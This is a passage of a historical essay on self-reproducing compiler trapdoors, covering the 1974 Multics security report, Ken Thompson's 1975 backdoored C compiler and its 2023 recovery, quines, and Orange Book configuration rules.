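# Self-reproducing compiler trapdoors: from the 1974 Multics report to diverse double-compiling and trained models

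## Compilers, executables and programs that copy themselves

A self-reproducing compiler trapdoor is a hidden alteration in a compiler, the program that turns the source code programmers write into a file a computer can run. The altered compiler plants backdoors in other programs as it builds them, and it copies the alteration into any new version of the compiler it builds. The owner of a computer can read all the source code on it, including the compiler's, find nothing wrong, and rebuild every program from that code, and the backdoors will still be there. A US Air Force report on the Multics operating system described the possibility in 1974, and Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, had working code by June 1975. Most programmers know the idea from Thompson's Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), which is why many call it the "trusting trust" attack.

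### Source code, executables and the chain of compilers

Programmers write source code, which is human-readable text in a language such as C or Python. A processor cannot run this text directly, so a compiler translates it into an executable, a file of numbers that encode very small instructions. Many people call an executable a "binary". David A. Wheeler, who worked out the main defence against the attack, avoids "binary" in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009) because all data in a modern computer is binary.

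Wheeler also defines the correspondence between source and executable that readers of source code usually take for granted. An executable corresponds to a source if, on a machine that works properly, it always behaves as the source specifies. Otherwise, it is corrupted, whether by accident or on purpose. A reviewer can learn about the running program from the source only if the two correspond. Reviewers could inspect the executable instead, but Wheeler judges doing so repeatedly to be impractical because compilers are large, change often, and rearrange code heavily to make it faster.

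A compiler is itself an executable, so somebody had to compile it. Many languages have a self-hosting compiler, meaning one written in the language it compiles. When a group designs a new language, no compiler for it exists yet, so the group writes version 1 in an older language and builds it with an existing compiler. This first step is called bootstrapping. The group then rewrites the compiler in the new language, and version 1 compiles that source code into version 2. Programmers improve the source code, version 2 compiles it into version 3, and each version can compile the next in this way for decades. Eventually nobody needs the source code in the older language.

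The compiler for Rust, a language for systems software, has a history of this kind. Its developers wrote the first one in OCaml, an older language, and abandoned it long ago, according to the rustc-dev-guide's *What Bootstrapping does*, part of the project's manual for contributors. A build today begins by downloading a recent executable of the compiler, called stage 0. Stage 0 compiles the current source into stage 1. Stage 1 compiles the same source again into stage 2, and stage 2 is what users receive. (The guide uses "bootstrapping" more loosely, for the whole routine of building a new compiler with an older one.)

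Each compiler in such a chain is built from two inputs, its own source code and the previous compiler's executable, so someone who reads all of the source still has not inspected the executable.

### A number that appears nowhere in the source

Information can travel down the chain through the executables alone. Thompson's lecture gives a harmless example from the Unix C compiler, and Russ Cox (2023) retells it with the newline character in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*.

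Inside a computer each character is a number, and the character that ends a line is number 10. A programmer who wants a newline inside a piece of quoted text types two characters, a backslash and an n, and the compiler replaces the pair with the number 10. The part of the compiler's source that handles this, once it has read a backslash, looks roughly like this:

```
if(c == 'n')
    c = '\n';
```

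If the next character is an n, the result is a newline. This is circular because the source defines `\n` using `\n`, and the number 10 does not appear in it.

The answer lies in the order of events. When the programmer first added this feature, no existing executable of the compiler could handle `\n`, so the lines above would not have compiled. The programmer therefore wrote the number out:

```
if(c == 'n')
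    c = 10;
```

The old executable compiled this into a new executable that turned `\n` into 10. Once that was installed, the programmer could change the source to the circular version. When the new executable compiled that version, it replaced `'\n'` with 10, as it did in any program. The resulting executable therefore contained the 10 too, as did every later one, even though the number no longer appeared in the source.

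Thompson points out that the circular version is useful because it is portable. The same text works on a machine whose character set has a different number for the newline. His worked example is the vertical tab, `\v`, which is number 11, and he describes the step with the bare number as a way to "train" the compiler.

The same thing happens in current software. Rodarmor's *Whence '\n'?* traces the newline's value back through the Rust compiler, whose source defines `\n` only in terms of itself. The early version of the compiler, written in OCaml, did not state the value either, because it relied on OCaml's `\n`. The OCaml compiler's source does contain the number, written in decimal as 10. By Rust 1.81.0, the value had passed from one Rust executable to the next at least 81 times since version 1.0.

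If the first programmer had mistyped the number as 11 and then switched to the circular version without noticing, each later executable would turn `\n` into 11. A reviewer would not find the mistake by reading the source, because the source would no longer contain it, and recompiling would only copy it into the next executable. Somebody would soon notice this mistake because text would stop breaking into lines, but a deliberate fault that takes effect only rarely could last much longer.

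### A program that prints its own source

The newline survives because the clean source still has a line that refers to it. A backdoor has no such line, so to keep it through each rebuild, the compiler must insert all of it again, including the code that does the inserting. The attacker therefore needs code that can write out its own text.

A program that prints exactly its own source code is called a quine, after the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, a name Douglas Hofstadter popularised. LMU's *Quine Programs*, a university teaching page, states that a quine may not do this by opening the file it is stored in. The altered compiler cannot read its source from a file either, because the attacker has deleted the altered source by the time the compiler runs.

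The obvious attempts fail. The Python program `print('hello')` prints `hello`, which leaves out the `print` and the brackets. Wrapping the whole program in a second `print` gives a longer program that prints the first one, and again the outermost layer is missing from the output. However many layers one adds, the program stays longer than what it prints. *Zip Files All The Way Down* (2010), on Cox's blog research!rsc, works through these failures and arrives at the way out, which is to write down the whole program as a piece of text with a gap in it, and then to fill the gap with that same text. In Python 3 it fits on one line:

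```
s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)
```

The characters between the quotation marks are data. At first, Python only stores them under the name `s`. Everything outside the quotation marks is code, including `print(s%s)`, which produces the output. The percent sign between the two `s`'s is an operator that fills the gaps in the text on its left with the value on its right, which here is the same text.

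Filling in goes from left to right through the data:

1. The characters `s=` have no special meaning, so Python copies them as they are.
2. The mark `%r` is the gap. It stands for "put the value here, written as it would appear in source code", so Python inserts the whole of the data with quotation marks around it.
3. The characters `;print(s` come out unchanged.
4. The pair `%%` is the way to ask for a single percent sign, so one percent sign comes out.
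5. The last two characters, `s)`, come out unchanged.

Joined in order, these pieces reproduce the original line, character for character. The program uses its data twice, once as a pattern for the code and once as the text quoted inside it. The same post gives a version in English: `print this, followed by its quotation: "print this, followed by its quotation:"`.

The C program in Thompson's lecture follows the same plan with a long list of numbers as its data. *Ken Thompson's "Trusting Trust" Quine* (2010) rebuilds it and explains that the program prints the list first as numbers, which reproduces the data, and then as characters, which reproduces the code.

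Thompson drew attention to two properties of his program. Another program can easily write it, and it can carry any amount of "excess baggage" that gets copied along with the rest. The Python line can do that too. If one adds the same comment in both places, the result is still a quine:

```
s='s=%r;print(s%%s)#baggage';print(s%s)#baggage
```

A comment has no effect when the program runs, but instructions can ride along in the same way.

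### A compiler with two triggers

A trapdoor, or backdoor, is hidden code that gives whoever planted it access or control when some secret condition is met. The standard example is a login program that accepts each user's proper password and also a secret password that opens every account. In Wheeler's terms, the trigger is the condition that activates the hidden code, and the payload is the code that then runs. In the login program, the trigger is someone typing the secret password, and the payload lets that person in. The program works correctly for everyone else, so ordinary testing is very unlikely to reveal the trapdoor.

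The altered compiler has triggers of its own, which depend on what it is compiling. It needs at least two, one to plant something of use to the attacker and one to keep the alteration going:

```
to compile a source text:
    if the text is the login program:
        add the secret password to it
    if the text is the compiler:
        add both of these tests to it
    translate the text into an executable
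```

Without the four lines in the middle, this compiler would translate every program as written. It makes its additions in memory during compilation and leaves the source files on disk unchanged.

To plant the alteration, the attacker adds these lines to the compiler's source, compiles it with the unmodified compiler and installs the result. The attacker then restores the original source, so no source file contains anything suspicious.

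What happens at the next rebuild is easier to follow in Wheeler's notation, where c(s, b) is the executable that results from compiling source s with compiler b. Let S be the clean source of the compiler, L the clean source of the login program, and A₁ the altered executable that the attacker installed. A cautious administrator reads S and L, finds them clean, and rebuilds the compiler:

A₂ = c(S, A₁)

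The input is the compiler's source, so the second trigger fires, and A₁ adds both tests to its copy of S before translating it. A₂ therefore has both tests, although S has neither. If the administrator rebuilds again, A₃ = c(S, A₂) has them for the same reason, and so does every later Aₙ. When one of these compiles the login program, the first trigger fires, and c(L, Aₙ) accepts the secret password. If the administrator had compiled the same source with an untampered compiler H, the result, c(S, H), would have been a compiler without either test.

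The line "add both of these tests to it" requires a quine because the text to be added includes that line and whatever it needs to work. Without the second trigger, the trapdoor would disappear the first time the compiler was rebuilt. If the second payload added only the login test, the trapdoor would last one more generation. A₂ would still corrupt the login program but would no longer detect the compiler, so A₃ would be clean. With a quine, the payload stores the text of both tests as data and uses it twice, as the Python line does. The quine copies the login test along with itself.

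Compiler developers routinely run a check that can miss this kind of trapdoor. They compile the compiler's source with an existing compiler to get m₀, compile it again with m₀ to get m₁, and again with m₁ to get m₂. If the compiler is sound, m₁ and m₂ should be identical. The check finds many accidental errors. But if the existing compiler carries the alteration, m₀, m₁ and m₂ all carry it, and m₁ can still match m₂. Wheeler notes that a corrupted compiler can pass for this reason. A match shows that recompiling no longer changes the executable, which is also true of an executable with a stable trapdoor.

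The scheme is fragile because its triggers have to recognise programs from their text, which programmers keep changing. If a revision of the compiler no longer sets off the second trigger, the next executable is clean, and so are the later versions built from it. If a trigger fires on the wrong program, the odd behaviour may expose the attacker. Wheeler thinks this fragility helps defenders less than one would hope. An attacker can add several narrow triggers aimed at different parts of the compiler, so that some still work when others fail. Programmers who run into a strange fault also often just change their code to avoid it.

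The alteration also depends on each new compiler being built by an executable that already contains it. Cox, a developer of the Go language, describes how people can build Go without relying on an existing Go executable. Go's compiler is now written in Go, but anyone can start from Go 1.4, whose source is in C, use it to build Go 1.5, use that to build Go 1.6, and continue to the present version. In Cox's view, this leaves no place for a backdoor that exists only in an executable. That seems right for a backdoor in an existing copy of Go, because the rebuild never runs that copy. However, the C compiler that builds Go 1.4 could still introduce a backdoor, and a C compiler is normally the product of a long series of earlier compilers.

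## The Air Force proposal for Multics, 1972–1974

Two officers at Hanscom Air Force Base in Massachusetts, Second Lieutenant Paul Karger and Major Roger Schell, wrote the Air Force report on Multics, an operating system that let many people share one large computer. Both had helped develop Multics at MIT, Karger as an undergraduate and Schell as a doctoral student, and both had left the project months before anyone considered the study. Karger and Schell wrote in *Thirty Years Later* (2002) that Multics had been the most secure operating system the industry offered at the time.

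The Air Force wanted a computer in the Pentagon that people with different security clearances could use at the same time. No operating system at the time could reliably keep them out of each other's files, so the military usually dedicated each machine to one level of secrecy and cleared every user to that level. An Air Force panel had estimated that this cost the Air Force alone up to $100 million a year extra. In February 1972, an Air Force study identified Multics, which the computer maker Honeywell sold, as a candidate. The Air Force proposed a project to strengthen its security, but Honeywell declined because it thought Multics was already secure enough. The Air Force therefore set out to collect evidence by breaking into it. The work ran from March 1972 to June 1973, and the report came out in June 1974, after Honeywell and MIT had fixed the flaws it described.

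### From a patched routine to a patched compiler

An intruder who gets in through a flaw may lose access when maintenance staff fix it. In *Multics Security Evaluation*, Karger and Schell (1974) pointed out that a trapdoor solves this problem, and they listed ways to plant one. An attacker could alter a program at the vendor's site while its author was still working on it, change an update on its way to the customer, send a false update on forged stationery, or tamper with the customer's stored copies.

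They thought the executable was the best place to hide a trapdoor. Maintenance staff read listings, which are printouts of the source code and the instructions the compiler made from it. Patching the executable afterwards does not change the listing, so only a bit-by-bit comparison of the two will reveal the patch. However, recompiling the routine from clean source removes the patch. Cox adds in *Fifty Years of Open Source Software Supply Chain Security* that most installations would not recompile without a reason, so a patch could still last a long time.

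A trapdoor in the compiler can survive recompilation of the system. Multics ran its most privileged code in ring 0, and most of that code was written in PL/I, a high-level language. An attacker could alter the PL/I compiler so that it detected when it was compiling a ring 0 module, added a trapdoor to the executable and left the addition out of the listing. Staff who recompiled the whole system to remove trapdoors would then reinsert them. Recompiling the compiler would not help either, because it was also written in PL/I, so the altered compiler would be compiling its own replacement.

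Karger and Schell covered all this in one paragraph. They described the trigger that fires on a ring 0 module, which has the same role as the login trigger in the previous section. They only implied the other trigger, which fires on the compiler's own source, by writing that the trapdoor "can maintain itself", but they spelled it out in 2002. They did not explain how the alteration would reproduce its own code. Because the altered compiler keeps its additions out of the listing, anyone who compared the executable with the listing bit by bit would still find them, provided that the comparison program had not been tampered with.

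In a footnote, Karger and Schell add that an attacker could put an entirely analogous trapdoor in an assembler. An assembler does much less than a compiler, because the programmer has already written out the machine's instructions one at a time in readable form. By their argument, a cautious customer could not avoid the problem by switching to this simpler tool.

Karger and Schell also described a variant in which the attacker alters the code that starts the system, so that it inserts other trapdoors each time the computer starts. Recompiling the affected modules would achieve little, since the next start would alter them again. Recompiling the start-up code from clean source should remove the trapdoor, but they expected few people to look there because system initialization was usually so complex and poorly understood. In 2002 they cited boot-sector viruses, which load as a computer starts,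 as a common form of this attack.

The compiler trapdoor would take more work than the others because the attacker must know the compiler's design in detail. Karger and Schell estimated the work and expense at "perhaps five times the level" in their table. The table lists 18 hours of work and $80 of computer time for a simple trapdoor that they had planted, which would put the compiler version at about 90 hours and $400. They may instead have meant five times the whole break-in exercise, which took 257 hours and $1,560, or about 1,300 hours and $7,800 in total. The smaller estimate seems more likely because the sentence before it in their report compares the compiler trapdoor with the other trapdoors.

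Both figures are uncertain. The team kept no accounts, although Karger and Schell were confident that their numbers were not too low for the work they had done. The factor of five was a judgement about something nobody had tried. The 18 hours exclude the work of breaking in, which the table counts separately. They assumed the skill of a recent computer science graduate with nine months of experience programming Multics. They said that even several hundred times the cost would be insignificant to a foreign agent, so the estimate could be badly wrong without affecting their conclusion.

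### What the team planted

The Air Force team planted simple trapdoors in single routines to see whether they would survive and spread, but it did not build the compiler trapdoor its report proposed. Ken Thompson took the idea from the report and built one. He later corrected the citation in his lecture to name the report.

The team put one trapdoor in a routine called `del_dir_tree` on MIT's Multics machine, a Honeywell 645. They then learned that programmers were about to change and recompile that routine for the next release, which would have removed it. Just before the release, they put a trapdoor in another routine, `check$device_name`, instead.

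Programs that call `check$device_name` pass it three items, the last of which is a place to put an error code. The team patched the executable so that, just before returning, the routine checked the 72 bits next to the error code in memory. If they matched a password that the team had chosen, the routine first copied one word of memory from one address to another, both supplied by the caller. In an ordinary call, these bits held something unrelated, and the routine returned as usual. Since the routine ran in ring 0, the caller could use the patch to read or overwrite any word there. A 72-bit password has about 4.7 × 10²¹ possible values, so other programs were unlikely to match it by chance. The team fit most of the new instructions inside the existing file, in space where the compiler had stored the routine's name for a debugging program, which could not run in ring 0 anyway.

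To install the patch, the team used flaws they had already found to pose as the staff who maintained the system library. They changed both stored copies of the executable and then set the modification dates back, because the staff checked those dates regularly. The trapdoor would take effect when the staff next made a system tape. In the spring of 1973 the team told Honeywell what they had done. Honeywell recompiled the routine once from its clean source, which was enough to keep the trapdoor from reaching other sites.

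The team also wanted to know whether a vendor would distribute a trapdoor without noticing it. Multics was then moving from the 645 to the new Honeywell 6180. In 1974 Karger and Schell only hinted at this experiment, writing that they had inserted "a change which could have included a trap door" in the software that went to MIT's 6180 and from there to every other 6180 in the field. In 2002 they named the routine, `hcs_$set_ring_brackets_`, and called the change a trapdoor. They had confirmed that Honeywell delivered it to the Air Force Data Services Center in the Pentagon basement. The trapdoor was harmless as planted, but changing a single instruction would have made it dangerous.

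Despite the published hint, nobody found the trapdoor until about a year after the report appeared. General Motors was then running an intensive security audit of its own Multics installation, and an odd error returned by the altered routine led to the discovery. The episode is good evidence that a trapdoor could pass a vendor's quality checks and reach its customers. It is weaker evidence of how long a dangerous trapdoor would have lasted. An attacker with more to lose might have avoided the odd error, but would also have had to use the trapdoor at some point and risk being noticed.

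Accounts of the episode conflict. Tom Van Vleck, one of the designers of Multics, writes in *How the Air Force cracked Multics Security* that nobody ever discovered a back door in any 6180 Multics. Karger and Schell are probably the better witnesses because they planted the change, and they note that a page on Van Vleck's Multics website describes its discovery (though the page wrongly credits the planting to the MITRE Corporation, which supported the study). Van Vleck may not count a trapdoor that had been made harmless. Karger and Schell seem to make the same exception, since they also write in their retrospective that they left no trapdoors behind when the analysis ended, which is hard to reconcile with the discovery at General Motors unless the harmless one does not count. The staff at MIT were apparently less sure that no trapdoors remained, because for several years they contacted the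 two men about unexplained crashes in case a forgotten trapdoor was the cause.

### Source code on delivery

When the Air Force bought Multics for the Pentagon, its contract required Honeywell to deliver the source code so that the Air Force could recompile the system. Van Vleck recalls that the requirement covered all of the source code and that the Air Force could, in theory, have inspected every line.

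This was a sensible answer to patched executables, but Karger and Schell had already seen a weakness in it. The source code would protect the Air Force from a patch only if it recompiled the executables. Recompiling would remove any patches, but the new executables would then depend on the delivered source and on the compiler. Regular recompilation "could play directly into the hands" of an attacker who had also changed the source, because the customer would be building the attacker's version. A change in the source is easier to see than a patch, but Karger and Schell expected a subtle change in a complicated algorithm to get past all but the closest reading. Comparing copies of the source would not expose the change either if the attacker had altered every copy.

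Even if the source was clean, the Air Force would still have had to compile it with Honeywell's PL/I compiler, which might have contained a self-reproducing trapdoor. Van Vleck concludes that the Air Force would have needed to write its own PL/I compiler from scratch to rule this out.

The demand for source code made an attack more expensive, because an attacker could no longer rely on a simple patch to last. But Karger and Schell estimated that a compiler trapdoor would cost only about five times as much as a simple patch, which would hardly have deterred a foreign government.

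### The compiler in class A1

Schell later had a leading role at the National Computer Security Center, which was responsible for the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, the Defense Department's standard for rating secure computer systems. The standard, commonly called the Orange Book, has classes from D, the lowest, to A1, the highest. Karger and Schell wrote in 2002 that the compiler trapdoor was the basis for an A1 requirement that vendors generate new versions of a system from source, using a compiler under strict configuration control. Such control requires every change to be reviewed, approved and recorded.

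The wording of the Department of Defense's Orange Book differs slightly from this description. Its *Requirement Directory*, an appendix that sets out how each requirement changes from class to class, already includes the rule about generating new versions from source at B2, two classes below A1. A vendor at B2 also needed tools to compare each new version with the previous one and confirm that it contained only the intended changes. A1 put those tools under "strict configuration control" and required the vendor to protect the master copies of "all material used to generate the TCB" (the trusted computing base, the part of a system that enforces its security rules), but the requirement doesn't mention a compiler.

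A compiler could reasonably count as part of that material, and official guidance supports Karger and Schell's reading. In *A Guide to Understanding Configuration Management in Trusted Systems*, written for the National Computer Security Center, Menendez (1988) listed what a vendor had to keep under configuration management. The list included the tools used to generate the current version, which Menendez noted only A1 required. Karger and Schell were therefore describing A1 much as the center understood it, although Menendez also warned that ratings depended on the Orange Book alone.

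Even on that reading, the rule protects a compiler only from later tampering. Configuration control has to begin with an existing executable, which may already contain a self-reproducing trapdoor. The comparison tools might not reveal it, because a trapdoor present in both the old and new versions is not a change. The Orange Book left the correctness of compilers, assemblers and loaders to future systems beyond A1. Multics, with the improvements that the Air Force study had helped to justify, received a B2 rating in 1985, and that class did not require Honeywell to put its compiler under configuration control.

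## Thompson's working version at Bell Labs, 1975

Ken Thompson built a compiler trapdoor at Bell Labs within about a year of the Air Force report. For nearly five decades, outsiders knew of it only through his lecture and his colleagues' recollections, and some doubted that it existed. In *trusting trust code*, a message sent to a Unix history mailing list when the code appeared, Garcia (2023) admitted to having always wondered whether the trapdoor was just a thought experiment.

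The code became public because Cox asked Thompson for it. Thompson gave the closing talk at the Southern California Linux Expo on 12 March 2023, according to SCALE's *Keynote* (2023), the conference's page for the session. Afterwards an audience member jokingly asked whether he still had a backdoor in every copy of Linux and of gcc, a widely used C compiler. Thompson said he did not, and added that he had been waiting since he wrote the paper for someone to ask whether he had the code, but nobody had. Cox saw the recording that September and immediately emailed him. Thompson sent back a file named `nih.a`, short for "not invented here", and Cox published it with detailed notes on 25 October 2023.

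Another copy of the archive, `nih.a`, was already public but had gone unnoticed. It was on one of the old tape images that Dennis Ritchie, who created the C language, gave to the Unix archivist Warren Toomey in 1997. Toomey posted the full set in July 2023. Thompson's copy of the archive dates from 1998 and Ritchie's from 3 July 1975, but the files inside are the same, so it is very unlikely that Thompson rewrote the program from memory later.

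Cox dates the code to between June 1974 and June 1975, most likely early 1975. The later limit comes from the archive's timestamps, which show that both files inside last changed shortly after midnight on 19 June 1975. For the earlier limit, Cox points to the Fifth Edition of Unix, released in June 1974, on which the backdoor could not have copied itself. The backdoor sits in the preprocessor, the part of the compiler that prepares the source text for translation. In the Fifth Edition, the preprocessor handled only files that began with the character `#`, and the compiler's own source file did not. The Air Force report also dates from June 1974.

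### How the program works

The archive contains a 99-line C file and a 20-line script that prepares it for use. The C file has two functions, `codenih` and `repronih`, and an array of numbers, `nihstr`. Thompson put them into `cc`, the program that read a C source file, preprocessed it and passed the result on for translation.

An altered `cc` calls `codenih` after reading each line of source. The function first checks whether the user has asked only for the preprocessor's output, which shows the source as it stands just before translation, and does nothing if so. Thompson's additions were ordinary C text and would otherwise have been visible there. Ritchie (1982) mentioned this precaution in *Joy of reproduction*, a post to an online discussion group for C programmers, four decades before the code came out.

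Next, `codenih` skips any tabs and compares the line with `namep = crypt(pwbuf);`, the statement in the login program that encrypts the typed password for comparison with the stored one. If the line matches, `codenih` adds code to the end of it that tests whether the typed password is "codenih". If it is, the added code moves the two pointers used in the comparison to the ends of the two encrypted passwords, as if the program had already compared them and found no difference. The login program then lets the user in.

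Recognising the compiler takes three steps, and a counter that starts at zero keeps track of them:

1. `codenih` looks for `av[4] = "-P";`, a distinctive line in the source of `cc`. When it finds this line, it sets the counter to 1 and adds nothing.
2. If the counter is at 1, it looks for `while(getline()) {`, the start of the loop that reads the source. It adds a call to `codenih` there and raises the counter to 2. Other programs might well contain the same line, which is why the first step has to come before it.
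3. If the counter is at 2, it looks for `fflush(obuf);`, which sends the processed text on. It adds a call to `repronih` and raises the counter to 3.

The text of the new compiler now calls two functions it does not define. At the end of each source file, the altered `cc` calls `repronih`. If the counter has reached 3, `repronih` adds the missing functions and the array to the end of the compiler's text. Otherwise, it returns at once.

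It does this the way a quine does. The array `nihstr` holds the program's text as numbers, one for each character, and a single percent sign marks where the array's own contents belong. `repronih` first writes the text before the percent sign as characters. It then goes back to the beginning and writes the whole text as numbers, which fills the new array. Finally, it skips to the percent sign and writes the remaining text as characters. A second percent sign in the program would break this procedure, so wherever the code tests for one, Thompson wrote its number instead (045 in octal).

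The script fills the array for the first time. It removes the tabs from the C file, leaving 1,163 bytes, then converts these to numbers and inserts them into the array. The finished file is 7,576 bytes long, mostly because each character needs several digits and a comma.

Cox had expected a more elaborate backdoor that looked for patterns in the compiler's internal representation of a program. Thompson's version only replaces text, and at first Cox could not believe it was so short. Matching exact text makes the triggers especially fragile, since even an extra space in the login line would have kept `codenih` from recognizing the login program. Thompson could accept this because he knew the exact text of both source files.

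### Cox's run on Sixth Edition Unix

The code fits the Sixth Edition C compiler without changes, so Cox ran it on an emulator, a program that imitates the old system. He copied the source of `cc`, added the two calls by hand and put Thompson's finished file at the end. He then compiled both the clean and the altered source with the clean compiler. The clean executable was 10,724 bytes and the altered one was 12,918, about a fifth larger.

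Cox next compiled the clean source with each compiler. The clean compiler produced another file of 10,724 bytes, while the altered one produced 12,918 bytes, even though the source no longer contained any of Thompson's code. The larger file differed from the compiler that built it by six bytes, because the compiler stores the name of the source file in the executable, and Cox had named the altered source `ccevil.c` and the clean one `cc.c`. Compiling `cc.c` once more with that file produced an exact copy of it.

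Cox installed this compiler and rebuilt it and the login program from clean source. The new compiler was again 12,918 bytes, and he could log in to the administrator's account with the password "codenih".

Someone could have detected the alteration from the compiler's size, but only by comparing it with a clean executable of the same version. Administrators who built every compiler with the altered one would have seen 12,918 bytes each time and had no reason to think that was too large.

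Cox also wrote a modern version for the Go compiler, to show that the method does not depend on old software. It intercepts the source text as the compiler reads it and changes a program that prints "hello, world" so that it prints "backdoored!" instead. Cox installed the altered compiler, discarded his changes to the source and reinstalled the compiler from the clean source, but the test program still printed "backdoored!".

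### How PWB got the compiler

Thompson tried his compiler on colleagues in the Programmer's Workbench group, or PWB, which worked at the Bell Labs site in Piscataway, New Jersey, and developed Unix tools for other programmers. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John Mashey* (2018), Mashey, a member of the group, said that Unix had no polished releases at the time, so people from PWB went to Murray Hill, where Thompson and Ritchie worked, and copied whatever was new from Thompson's machine.

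Ritchie was often adding features to C at the time and rewriting the compiler to use them, so an old compiler could seldom compile the source of the newest one. The first compiler to handle `\n` needed the bare number 10 for the same reason. PWB therefore had to take the new executable along with the source. Mashey (1982), in *Joy of Reproduction*, a same-day reply to Ritchie's post, thought this had helped the trap considerably. Even a group that wanted to build everything itself had to start from an executable made by Thompson and Ritchie.

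Thompson said in 2023 that he had "got somebody to steal it" in a controlled way, and had then tracked whether they found the backdoor. Doug McIlroy, who was Thompson's manager, wrote in *Thompson trojan put into practice* (McIlroy, 2021), a thread on the Unix history mailing list, that a vigilant person at PWB had noticed an experimental compiler on the research machine and grabbed it. The two accounts are consistent if Thompson left the compiler where PWB was likely to find it. He may have picked PWB because its members had been complaining to him and Ritchie about security problems, which the fuller copy of Mashey's post in *Need trojan horse info* (Plotnick, 1983) mentions.

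Some later accounts name a different victim. *"Unix Support Group" event*, an entry in the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's catalogue of attacks on software suppliers, says that Thompson lured Bell Labs' Unix Support Group with a feature that was not backwards-compatible, and that the backdoor reached the login program within a month. The entry relies on secondary sources. Cox compared many tellings and concluded that the group was PWB, as Thompson and Mashey also say. Mashey moved to the Unix Support Group in 1977, which might explain the confusion.

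### The compiler that kept growing

The version that PWB took had a bug. Thompson (2021) explained in the same thread that the compiler grew by one byte when PWB recompiled it, and by another byte the next time. After that, "they played with it until they broke the quine part".

Thompson had earlier told Cox that the extra byte was a zero added to a string, which Cox infers must have been `nihstr`. The last number in `nihstr` is a zero that marks the end, and `repronih` should stop there without copying it as part of the text. If `repronih` copies that zero and then adds a new one, the array grows by one byte in each generation. Thompson did not keep the faulty version, and the surviving code does not have the bug. Cox reintroduced it by making `repronih` go by the array's full length, but doubts that Thompson's original mistake looked like that.

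Cox also points out that Sixth Edition executables always had an even number of bytes, so the file would have grown by two bytes at every second recompilation, not by one byte each time as in the story.

The bug would probably have exposed the trapdoor during the developers' routine check, in which they rebuilt a compiler and compared the results. Cox's run showed that the corrected version passes that check. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* warns against counting on future attackers to make the same mistake, since they can easily run the check themselves.

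### Whether PWB understood what it had found

In 2021 Thompson was not sure whether PWB's members had realised what was happening, and in 2023 he said that they had broken the backdoor without finding out what it was.

Mashey remembers it differently. In his 1982 post he wrote that PWB noticed a name in the compiler's namelist, the list of function and variable names stored in the executable, that did not appear in the source. He wrote that PWB would never have found the backdoor if Thompson had not been "lazy" and made the extra code a separate function. He also conceded that nobody would have known what had happened if Thompson had not left everything lying around. In the oral history he added that his officemate probably found the name, and that he himself then logged on to Thompson's machine and found the code there.

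John Linderman's reply to Thompson's message supports part of this (Linderman, 2021). He recalled that Larry Wehr ran `nm`, which prints the namelist, and found a subroutine that was not in the source. Linderman thought the extra byte might have prompted Wehr to look. If so, PWB found the strange name because it had noticed the compiler getting larger.

Mashey's account is probably right on this point. He was describing what he and his own group had done, while Thompson was judging from outside what they had understood. Mashey also wrote his account down in 1982, seven years after the events, and the surviving code fits it, since the names `codenih` and `repronih` appear nowhere in the clean source. His memory is not perfect, though. He twice recalled reading *The Shockwave Rider*, a novel about an unstoppable computer worm, shortly before the backdoor turned up, but in 1982 he put the gap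 at several weeks and in 2018 at less than a week. The novel came out in early 1975, so PWB probably took the compiler that spring or later.

The accounts of how the backdoor ended are harder to reconcile. Ritchie wrote that it lasted several months, until someone copied the preprocessor's executable from another system. This would have worked at once, because the altered compiler played no part in making the copy. Thompson said that PWB broke the backdoor's ability to copy itself while experimenting. According to thaliaarchi's secondary notes, *Trusting Trust*, PWB removed the backdoor by accident when debugging the compiler and rebuilding it from assembly code. This is also possible, because `codenih` recognises only lines of C. PWB may have done more than one of these things, and the sources do not settle which came first.

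Whichever version is correct, PWB noticed that something was wrong, though several writers once believed it had not. Wheeler writes on his page that he used to think nobody had detected the compiler, but he corrects this based on Thompson's 2021 message. He still sees no evidence that anyone recognised it as an attack, but he does not discuss Mashey's posts there.

Schneier (2006), in *Countering "Trusting Trust"*, gave a more dramatic account in which the victim never noticed the backdoor, even after disassembling the executables, because the compiler had also rigged the disassembler, the tool that turns an executable back into readable instructions. The surviving code has triggers only for the login program and for `cc`. The version that PWB received is lost and could have had a third trigger, but if Mashey and Linderman are right, PWB found the extra function with an ordinary tool for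 inspecting executables, which Thompson had evidently not altered.

### Whether it left Bell Labs

Ritchie promised in his 1982 post that no distributed version of Unix had ever included the backdoor. He admitted to "considerable temptation", because the National Security Agency (NSA) was acquiring Unix at about that time. Mashey recalls overhearing Thompson and Robert Morris, a colleague who sometimes consulted for the agency, laughing about the exploit. Mashey thinks it must have been Thompson who wondered whether they could get it into the NSA. The other, presumably Morris, replied that the agency did not really have a sense of humour.

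The published lecture left room for rumours. In *Trojan horses*, another post to a Unix discussion group, William LeFebvre (1985) wrote that he had remembered Thompson saying in the lecture that the compiler never left Bell Labs, but found no such statement when he checked. He then invited readers to suppose that it had left.

The best-known rumour is in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang. Its editor, Eric Raymond, had heard two reports that the altered login program reached BBN, a research company in Massachusetts, and that someone had used it to log in there late one night under the name "kt". Thompson told Cox that the program could not have reached BBN. *That Time Ken Thompson Wrote a Backdoor into the C Compiler* (Kepe, 2025) reproduces a 2011 email in which Thompson had already written that he built the compiler but did not distribute it.

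Cox also objects that the altered login program accepts "codenih" only as the password of an existing account, so it would not have let Thompson log in to BBN's machine under a name that had no account there. This contradicts an early version of the Jargon File's entry for *back door*, according to which the secret password admitted Thompson whether or not he had an account. The objection is weaker against the BBN story, because BBN could have had an account named "kt". The stronger evidence against that story is that Thompson and Ritchie both denied that the compiler was distributed, and that Cox found no telling of the PWB episode in which it went beyond PWB.

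## The Turing Award lecture and the first attempts at a defence, 1983–2004

Thompson gave his lecture in October 1983 at the annual conference of the Association for Computing Machinery, which gives the Turing Award. The three-page text appeared in the society's magazine in August 1984. Thompson began with his quine and then the `\v` example, and combined the two in a compiler with a self-reproducing trapdoor aimed at the login program. He said that he had planted this trapdoor but did not mention PWB, which may be why some readers took it for a thought experiment.

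Thompson credited the idea to an Air Force critique of Multics that he could no longer find. He cited it as "Unknown Air Force Document" and asked readers to help him identify it. Karger and Schell sent him a new copy of their report, and he corrected the citation in a 1989 reprint.

### The argument of the lecture

The lecture is informal, but its argument runs roughly like this:

1. A compiler can build an executable that does things its source code does not specify.
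2. An altered compiler can put its alteration into every later version of itself, even if the compiler's source is clean.
3. Therefore, nobody can find the alteration by reading source code, including the compiler's.
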